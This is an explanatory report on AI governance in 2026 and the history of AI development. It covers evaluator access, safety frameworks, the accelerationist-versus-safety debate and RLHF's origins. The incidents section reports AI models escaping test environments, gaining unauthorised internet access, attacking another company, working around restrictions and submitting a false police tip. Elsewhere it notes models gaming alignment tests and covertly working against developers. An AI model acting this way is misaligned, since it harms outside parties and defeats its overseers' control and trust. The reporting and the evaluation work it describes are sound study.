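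Anthropic soon used its redaction power on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made the redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

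Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including its finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of that speedup to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and saying that a decision not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

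OpenAI's programme is more restricted. On 12 September Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.
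- **Transluce** has a six-week pilot to check how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, as it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** is examining what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask for a redaction because evidence is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights in *A Pilot Towards Embedded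 Evaluations* (2026) and considers them essential.

Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts it without being approved by OpenAI in advance. No assessor can read the internal Slack messages where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's promise, and thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

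The terms are still better than they were. In June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up before METR could publish it. Anthropic allows deeper access than OpenAI does now, but it has also withheld a lot from the public after letting evaluators in.

Google and Meta allow some outside scrutiny, but less than Anthropic or OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, including the unedited reasoning that the models write before answering. Google DeepMind has also run a pilot in which, according to three of its staff quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the tests. Meta answered the Future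 of Life Institute's survey, but reviewers marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. xAI has given METR access to models in the past, but it did not take part in the *Frontier Risk Report*, and in 2026, for the first time, it did not return the institute's survey.

Deeper access won't settle everything, because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. For example, they report good scores on alignment tests when training may only have taught the models to game those tests.

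### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the models behind the Hugging Face attack had escaped a closed test environment. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the trouble had started two months earlier, when models in training found an unauthorised way onto the internet. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing firms had also seen its models act beyond the limits of cybersecurity tests. It attributed this to the test configurations and the models' growing abilities.

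Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police filtered it out as spam but called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

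On the public evidence, OpenAI's July incident was more serious because its models broke into another company. Both developers had trouble noticing what their systems were doing. According to Cotra, both reported slowing their reinforcement learning afterwards to improve safety.

These disclosures don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic have more incidents than other developers. The number of incidents the public hears about is roughly the number that happen, multiplied by the share the company notices and the share of those it publishes. Suppose two companies each have 40 incidents. One notices 30 and publishes them all, while the other notices 10 and publishes two. The second company looks fifteen times safer but is probably more dangerous, because it can't fix the problems it hasn't noticed.

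Visibility can also hurt a company's ratings. The institute's reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which had moved into it early. They cited a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Dario Amodei has said he doesn't know how the military used Claude in that case. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also dropped their bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence work. In other domains, the ratings are biased against less visible companies, because a company that publishes nothing gets an F.

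A fairer comparison would look at how serious each incident was, how quickly the company found it and whether the company disclosed it before it had to. Mandatory reporting would help. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Neither law covers every case in which a model does something unintended, so developers still have a lot of discretion over whether to report smaller incidents that might give early warning.

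### Did rivals follow Anthropic's lead?

If the race to the top works as Anthropic hopes, its rivals should adopt good practices after Anthropic does, without anyone forcing them. Frontier safety frameworks are the best test because every major American developer now has one. The table lists the frameworks' dates alongside the international AI summits of those years.

| Developer | First framework | Nearest summit |
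|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Six weeks before Bletchley |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | The month after Bletchley |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Four days before Seoul |
| Meta | February 2025 | A week before Paris |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | The week of Paris |

OpenAI is the strongest evidence that other developers imitated Anthropic, since it published a safety policy within three months of Anthropic's and no law required it to. But it was also under some pressure from the British government, which had asked leading developers that autumn to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Meta and xAI seem much more to have been meeting a deadline. At Seoul, they and 14 other companies had promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit, and both did so with at most a few days to spare. xAI published only a draft, and it took six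 months to release the final version it had promised within three.

Governments took the content of the Seoul commitments largely from the companies that had adopted safety policies first. Signatories agreed to name the level at which a risk would become intolerable, describe how they would stay below it, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the same if-then structure. Anthropic's example therefore seems to have worked mostly by giving officials specific commitments to request, which they then obtained from companies that had shown little interest.

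Williams and Freund point out that the same thing happened with legislation. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the similar RAISE Act that December. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, shows developers how to comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers with the most capable models are meant to define tiers of risk and the safeguards for each. xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

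These rules require companies to have a framework but mostly let them decide how strict it is. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its duty to pause. Mistral, which is subject to European law, still came last in the index and had no published framework when the institute collected its evidence.

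### Did they copy the retreat as well?

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". In a comment published by the institute, Russell complained that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

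Anthropic's version 3.0 appeared in February 2026, after Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published policies that took rivals' behavior into account. Google DeepMind had written a year earlier that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Version 3.0, with its recommendations for the whole industry, looks rather like Google's earlier position, so Anthropic may have partly copied other developers, rather than all of them copying Anthropic.

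Google and OpenAI could instead have taken the idea from the escape clause Anthropic broadened in October 2024. A simpler explanation is that they all faced the collective action problem Anthropic later cited, and by 2025 their rivals were close. Anthropic's openness about giving up the promise may have made it easier for others to do the same, but they had already started. xAI had less to give up. Reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected them to decisions about releasing a model.

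Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Practices that require little sacrifice have lasted better than those that require a lot. A company can publish a framework or run a bug bounty without falling behind its competitors, but if it paused development, it could lose billions of dollars and some of its best staff.

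Embedded evaluators provide a second test. Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's and more than two weeks before any agreement with the White House, which is good evidence that OpenAI was imitating Anthropic. But details of the Hugging Face attack were alarming people throughout the field at the time, so he also had reason to offer something. The attack explains why OpenAI acted that month, and Anthropic's announcement probably explains why OpenAI promised "employee-like access".

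On 29 September the leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, when OpenAI announced its four assessors in November, it presented them as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. He thinks OpenAI's claim about the Accord is plausible. If so, the Accord set an easier standard than the pledge OpenAI had copied from Anthropic. Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

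The Accord covers companies that had not followed Anthropic's example. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, but the government can apply pressure in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its June release, citing national security, and OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions.

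Illinois's SB 315 will go further than the Accord. From January 2028, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. Before then, SpaceX may be the most revealing case, because the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, SpaceX's AI business, and SpaceX has now agreed to have a safety team and an auditor by the end of the month.

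## What do accelerationist and safety writers say about who is building AI?

Accelerationists tend to describe AI's builders as practical people whom "doomers" keep trying to stop. Several other writers, including an economist who favors fast progress, think the doomers did more than anyone to start the AI race. Both sides have evidence, partly because they mean different things by "building".

### Builders and "decels"

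On 10 July 2022, two months after e/acc was announced on Twitter, Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out its theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use energy, and that this eventually produces life, then intelligence, then companies and states. They consider capitalism a form of intelligence because markets move resources to the companies most useful to civilisation. In their view, regulators interfere with a process too complex for them to predict.

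Their main argument for competition rests on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which holds that average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies. Suppose two companies have 100 customers each, and one grows by 20% a year and the other doesn't grow. Average growth is 10% in the first year and 10.9% in the second, because the faster company then has more of the customers. If both had grown by 10%, the average would have stayed at 10%. By this argument, regulation that makes companies more alike slows improvement.

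The theorem shows only that a population gets better at growing, which is also true of a virus. It gives no reason to think the result will be good for people, and the two founders partly accept this, since they say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back. Variety is also safe only if civilisation can survive the worst variant, and safety writers doubt that it could survive the worst variant of advanced AI.

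Neither founder names a laboratory. They attribute the building of AI to competition, which people can only help or hinder. Those who hinder it are called "decels", short for decelerationists. According to The New Atlantis, e/acc's supporters think the typical decel is an employee of a big technology company who has settled for promotions. Early supporters included founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom, and many did not work on AI. One anonymous supporter urged people to "just build", whether that meant a family, a start-up or a spaceship, so "builder" here describes a person's character more than their job.

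Marc Andreessen made the case to a much larger audience on 16 October 2023 in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", credits markets and inventors with nearly all material progress, and calls central planning a "doom loop". His list of enemies includes "existential risk" and "tech ethics", as Axios noted in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). He also writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

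That last argument counts only the lives lost by waiting. Suppose AI could prevent 6 million deaths a year, roughly a tenth of the world's total. A year's delay would then mean 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. But if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 8 million lives on average. Whether a delay saves lives overall depends on how dangerous AI is and whether waiting makes it safer, and calling delay "murder" assumes the answers to both questions.

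A month later OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and accelerationists thought this proved them right. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, reports that Andreessen posted "E/acc!" the next day and reposted a thread in which a company founder told "doomer people" that they had taken their shot. Beff Jezos replied in the thread that effective altruists had always planned to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." David Sacks, a venture capitalist close to Elon Musk, wanted founders and investors to replace the board, and an ordinary company to replace the nonprofit.

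Their description fits the staff's revolt fairly well, since most of the people who did OpenAI's work wanted Altman back, but it fits the dismissal much less well. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, had started as OpenAI's research director in 2015 and had become its chief scientist, so he was as much a builder as anyone there. WilmerHale later reviewed the events and found that the dispute was not about safety or the pace of development. Accelerationists settled on their explanation within two days, when the board had said only that Altman had not always been candid with it.

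Doomers also seem to have held back little by then. Anthropic withheld Claude from release for some months in 2022. The March 2023 letter calling for a pause did not produce one, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released stronger models over the following year.

### What accelerationists have built

No founder in the census of frontier developers started a company in the name of e/acc. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot all date from 2023, when e/acc was most fashionable, but their founders gave other reasons for starting them. OpenAI and DeepMind are older than the movement, so their founders could not have done so.

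Guillaume Verdon, the man behind the Beff Jezos account, did start a hardware company, Extropic. The investor Joe Lonsdale describes e/acc as Verdon's "cultural counterforce" to movements that sow distrust of technology, and Extropic is his technical project. It makes chips out of "pbits", circuits that use the thermal noise in ordinary transistors to switch at random between 0 and 1. They work roughly like this:

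1. A programmer sets how strongly each pbit pushes its neighbours towards 0 or 1.
2. Each pbit adds up the pushes it receives. If the total is x, it becomes 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)).
3. The chip repeats this millions of times a second. The pattern of 0s and 1s settles into the probability distribution that the programmer wanted, and each reading of the chip is a random sample from it.

An ordinary chip has to calculate its random numbers, which takes energy. Extropic hopes to produce them with almost no energy. In *From One to One Billion* (2026), it promises up to 10,000 times better energy efficiency on suitable tasks.

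Extropic has little to sell so far. It described its first chip, X0, as too small to be commercially useful (Extropic, 2025). It finished designing a larger one, Z1, in summer 2026 and plans to give customers early access in 2027. Z1 has about 270,000 pbits and 215,904 adjustable connections between them. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, nearly two million times the number of connections in Z1. Weights and connections aren't strictly comparable, but nobody will be training a frontier model on Z1 soon.

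On 29 July Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent for up to $75 million from the US Commerce Department. The funding is somewhat at odds with its founder's earlier argument that free markets should work out what new technologies are for. Extropic responds, correctly, that federal programmes also bought the first integrated circuits, but this supports the kind of industrial policy that Andreessen's manifesto rejects.

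Judged by results, Meta is a better candidate for an accelerationist developer, and Andreessen joined its board in 2008. But the company gave its frontier models away mainly to avoid depending on rivals' platforms. Counting it as accelerationist because it moved fast and disliked talk of doom would mean counting much of the software industry too.

Mistral has a closer connection, because Andreessen's venture capital firm led its €385 million funding round in December 2023. But its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, shares little with e/acc's founders beyond a dislike of regulation. He doesn't believe in AGI, while they look forward to a "technocapital singularity".

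Pethokoukis points out in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that Andreessen helped write Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and then helped start the browser company Netscape. But the technology critic Molly White writes in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that he "has not meaningfully built anything in about twenty years". That is too harsh if investing counts as building, because Andreessen's firm has backed OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and even Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence.

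But if Andreessen's investments count as building AI, so do those of Jaan Tallinn, who backed DeepMind in 2011 and led Anthropic's first round ten years later, and so does Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy funded AGI work when few others would. Andreessen's firm mostly invested after OpenAI had shown that large models worked.

### "The greatest accelerationists"

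In February 2023, Altman made the opposite claim, writing on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to hasten AGI. Salon quotes him as saying that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman also credited him with helping DeepMind get funding when few respectable people would discuss AGI, and added that he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

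Altman was partly teasing a critic of his company, but he was also in a position to know. Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, which supports Altman's point about DeepMind. His point about OpenAI is harder to check. In the emails from 2015, Altman and Musk worry mostly about Google. But nobody would have feared Google's AI so much without believing that AGI was possible and would be enormously powerful, which Yudkowsky had been arguing for fifteen years.

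That April, Tyler Cowen, an economist who generally wants faster technological progress, quoted a comment by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*. Habryka said his community had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought he would feel better about a world without those companies. Cowen offered "Kudos" and wrote that "the Doomsters are de facto the greatest accelerationists".

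Cowen's reasoning was partly political. When voters trust one party more on a subject, mentioning that subject helps that party. He argued that the national security establishment similarly "owns" existential risk and foreign threats. The more people talk about doom, the more power over AI goes to security officials, who are unlikely to stop building it.

By 2026 security officials did have much more say, as Cowen had forecast. The Pentagon had tried to dictate how it could use Claude, and the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model. Cowen's explanation is less convincing, because officials had good reason to care about systems that could find and exploit software flaws, and would surely have noticed them without Yudkowsky.

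Émile Torres, a philosopher and former effective altruist who now attacks the movement, gave the fullest version of the argument that people who feared AGI founded the leading companies, funded them and made the idea of AGI respectable, in Salon in June 2024. One example is SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001 to discuss, among other things, "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote there. Torres says these people assumed that somebody would build AGI and trusted themselves to do it best, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain.

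The history is mostly sound, but Torres uses "doomer" very broadly. Torres applies it to Yudkowsky, who wants an international halt, and also to Altman and Musk, who at some point said that AI might kill everyone. By that definition, almost any founder who took AGI seriously before 2016 was a doomer, and it isn't surprising that people who took AGI seriously were the first to try building it. Torres also doubts that anyone promoted the idea more than Yudkowsky, but Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel, a researcher far more optimistic about the technology, and Ray Kurzweil's bestsellers reached many more readers than SL4.

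In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics and knew the rationalists early on, writes that the safety movement helped AI companies with recruitment as well as ideas and money. He says effective altruist leaders let the companies speak and recruit at their conferences from 2015, and leading safety advocates began to criticise the companies publicly only in 2022. He compares this with environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and got coal plants instead.

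He also says the result was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of whom then headed Yudkowsky's institute, whether warning people about AGI might inspire them to build it. Both said it might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh that risk. This is his own recollection, and he admits that at the time he imagined a race against foreign governments, not one between American companies.

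He writes that the movement found or trained "a substantial fraction" of the laboratories' best researchers, but he gives no numbers to support this. The claim is plausible for early Anthropic, but at DeepMind in 2018 neither the safety team nor the team trying to build AGI could find enough scientists who took AGI seriously. Richard Ngo and Remmelt Ellen have written longer histories of the movement's part in the race.

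Cowen, Torres and Landau-Taylor agree on much of the history but draw different conclusions from it. Cowen wants the movement to get credit for progress he welcomes, while Torres wants governments to stop listening to it. Landau-Taylor, who sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, thinks the movement is about to repeat its mistake by persuading Washington that AI is all-powerful, after which the military will build it.

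The census supports these writers on the three companies that have led in capability, all of which have safety-motivated origins. It supports them much less on the other developers, because fear of AI doesn't explain why Alibaba, Amazon or Meta trained large models.

### One ideology or two?

Another group of critics thinks doomers and accelerationists belong to the same intellectual tradition, despite their quarrel. Timnit Gebru and Torres made this case in an April 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, followers of the first four hope to use technology to improve or replace human beings and to spread intelligence through space. Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to the very distant future.

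Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters also wanted to breed or engineer better people. They argue that the bundle made AGI seem like a sensible goal, because a machine that could do everything might deliver utopia. They say engineers can't properly test a system with no defined purpose, so companies should build smaller systems for particular jobs.

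Some of e/acc's own writing fits this description. Beff Jezos and bayeslord want intelligence to leave biology behind and spread to the stars, and the name Extropic recalls extropianism, a technological movement of the 1990s. Many effective altruists also hope humanity will have a vast future among the stars, provided it survives AI first. White argues that both camps treat superhuman AI as imminent, which draws attention away from artists' rights, biased algorithms and the poorly paid workers who label data.

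The main objection is that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about almost everything that matters in practice. Yudkowsky wants to shut down data centres, while Andreessen wants to build many more of them. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets and have no interest in AGI. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who are both sympathetic to transhumanism, compared the theory to a conspiracy theory in 2023 and complained that it leaves out a long tradition of left-wing futurists. The link to eugenics is also a weak argument, because an idea's disreputable origins are a reason to look at it closely but don't make it false.

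TESCREAL also explains fewer developers than its authors suggest. It helps explain DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot also want AGI, but nobody has shown that they got the idea from Californian mailing lists. A scientist can want to build a thinking machine simply because it would be a remarkable achievement.

The journalist Karen Hao reached a similar conclusion from reporting inside OpenAI. Her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, based on about 300 interviews, describes the company as a contest between "boomers" and "doomers" who share a nearly religious belief in AGI. She compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires because, she says, they take other people's writing and art, use cheap labour in countries such as Kenya, and justify it all with a civilising mission. In her telling, both factions end up supporting the same concentration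 of power because each thinks AGI is too important to leave to anyone else.

Hao's detailed account of OpenAI helps explain how employees who feared AI and employees who were eager to build it could work together for so long. It is less useful as a description of the whole field, because OpenAI is unusual. Amazon, for example, trained a frontier model without a comparable conflict over what AI would mean for humanity.

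### People in neither camp

Most researchers may not belong to either side. In a study published in January 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. The median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, 27% chose the current pace and 38% chose faster progress.

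A researcher who gives those answers, seeing a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe but still wanting faster progress, is hard to call a doomer and doesn't sound much like Andreessen either. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. Since this is one of the safety movement's most basic ideas, most of these experts had evidently not learned their concern from Yudkowsky.

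Neither survey measured what the staff of frontier developers think. Both covered AI researchers generally, and most of the people Grace's team contacted didn't reply. The signatories of the July 2026 statement on pacing AI research are closer to that group, and CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported that Altman supported the idea. But the thousand or so signatories chose to sign, so they may not represent their colleagues. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, so most people at these companies did not sign, whatever they believed.

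The political scientist Dave Karpf suggests that money moves the rest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money", and that regulation can change which uses pay. White goes further and calls effective altruism and e/acc a "thin philosophical veneer" on the technology industry's usual greed. She asks where the billionaires are whose philosophy persuaded them that they shouldn't be rich.

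Belief in AGI, whether hopeful or frightened, mattered most in the early years, when there was no money in it. In 2010 a researcher who wanted to get rich would not have announced a plan to build AGI, because hardly any investor would listen. Money explains the later years well. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supplied tens of billions of dollars because they expected a return, and thousands of engineers joined for interesting work and very good pay.

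### What counts as building

Much of the disagreement goes away once each writer specifies what they mean by "building AI." The table sorts the main contributions by who made them.

| Kind of building | People who feared AI | Self-described accelerationists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding a frontier developer | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, arguably xAI | None in the census | The other seven |
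| Early money | Tallinn, Musk, Open Philanthropy, FTX | Andreessen's firm, in Mistral | High-Flyer, in DeepSeek |
| Later money | Little | Some, in OpenAI and xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Google |
| Methods and chips | Much of RLHF and scaling laws | Extropic's chips, not yet used at the frontier | The transformer, Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs |
| Making AGI a respectable goal | Yudkowsky, Legg | Little before 2022 | Kurzweil, Goertzel |
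| Everyday research and engineering | A minority, probably | Unknown | Most, probably |

Torres and Landau-Taylor rely on evidence about who founded the labs, funded them early and supplied the ideas, which is where people who feared AI had the largest role. Someone who thinks engineers and capital matter most will look at later funding and everyday research, and will conclude that both camps exaggerate their importance. Accelerationists' record is weakest on founding labs. They could fairly reply that e/acc is only four years old and was meant to defend builders from critics, which doesn't require training a model.

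Some kinds of building are also easier to replace than others. Another cloud company could have rented out the chips, but in 2010 few other people were ready to start DeepMind.

### The labels in 2026

The labels "accelerationist" and "doomer" were never very stable. In November 2023 accelerationists supported Altman, although he had said in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. The same week, Lichtenberg described Musk, who had launched xAI four months earlier, as the leader of the doomers. Later, 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied "decel", e/acc's favourite insult, to Trump, whom many accelerationists had supported.

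On 12 September 2026, the leaders of the biggest laboratories all publicly supported slowing AI development. Days earlier, an Anthropic employee had resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", according to Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier at 10:00 a.m. Washington time. Berkowitz reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis followed at 7:00 p.m. Musk's support surprised Berkowitz, who says Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Musk had in fact signed the 2023 pause letter, but he then spent three years building increasingly large models.

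Sacks, who had demanded Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, now dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the announcement was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". He and others also warned that China would catch up.

Not every accelerationist took his side. Ten days after Amodei's essay, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao argued for slowing down on accelerationist grounds in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026). His subtitle adapts a soldiers' saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Someone who wants AI as soon as possible can therefore still support Amodei's plan, if they expect a disaster or a public backlash to delay AI more than a slower pace would.

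## Did safety-motivated people speed AI up?

Safety-motivated people almost certainly sped AI up, because they led much of the research behind ChatGPT and its first rivals. The size of the effect is far less clear. Guesses range from a few days to several years, partly because some are about one researcher and others are about a whole company or movement. Tyler Cowen and Émile Torres both called the safety movement a cause of the AI race, but they talked mostly about ideas, money and founders. The technical work is easier to trace, and the people who did it usually gave a safety reason for it.

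### From backflips to ChatGPT

Modern RLHF dates from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. Legg had co-founded DeepMind, and Brown and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. The team showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. Training on the answers taught the simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in code but easy to recognise. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did. The team calculated that 5,000 judgements took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

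In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano explained why he had wanted RLHF. He expected the simplest way to align AI would be to have people rate what a system does and train it to do what they rate highly. He also expected this to fail once systems did things people couldn't evaluate, and he wanted to work on fixes. For example, AI systems might help people judge, or two systems might argue opposite sides in front of a human, as his colleague Geoffrey Irving proposed. Leike and others set out a related plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). All these schemes needed a working version of RLHF first, and in 2017 most researchers thought human feedback was too expensive to train on.

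Christiano and Irving then turned to language models. An early attempt in 2017 didn't look promising, but a team under Irving finished its first project in 2019, and Christiano led a follow-up on summarising text.

Richard Ngo, who worked on DeepMind's safety team and later at OpenAI, recounts these years in *What just happened?*. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on the first GPT. Amodei pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, largely because he thought alignment research needed stronger models. He told Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with". Irving agreed, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

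Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues wanted to go more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as it could but delay releasing the model, so that OpenAI would have a head start on less careful developers. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind, and OpenAI opened it to outside developers in June 2020.

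That January, four of Anthropic's seven future founders (Amodei, Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish) and several colleagues had published their paper on scaling laws. A model's prediction error was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the error by about 11%, and this trend held over several orders of magnitude.

Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible. He first cited it as a sign that Amodei wouldn't withhold research even when it would obviously speed up AI. He withdrew that claim after one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had waited about six months to publish the paper, and another said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it.

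OpenAI's alignment team then applied RLHF to GPT-3 itself in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors to write good answers and to rank answers from the models, trained GPT-3 on both, and called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

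The team's safety reason for the work was that researchers learn to align future systems by aligning current ones and seeing what works. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that RLHF had made the models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT used under 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, which could be good news for both alignment research and OpenAI's sales.

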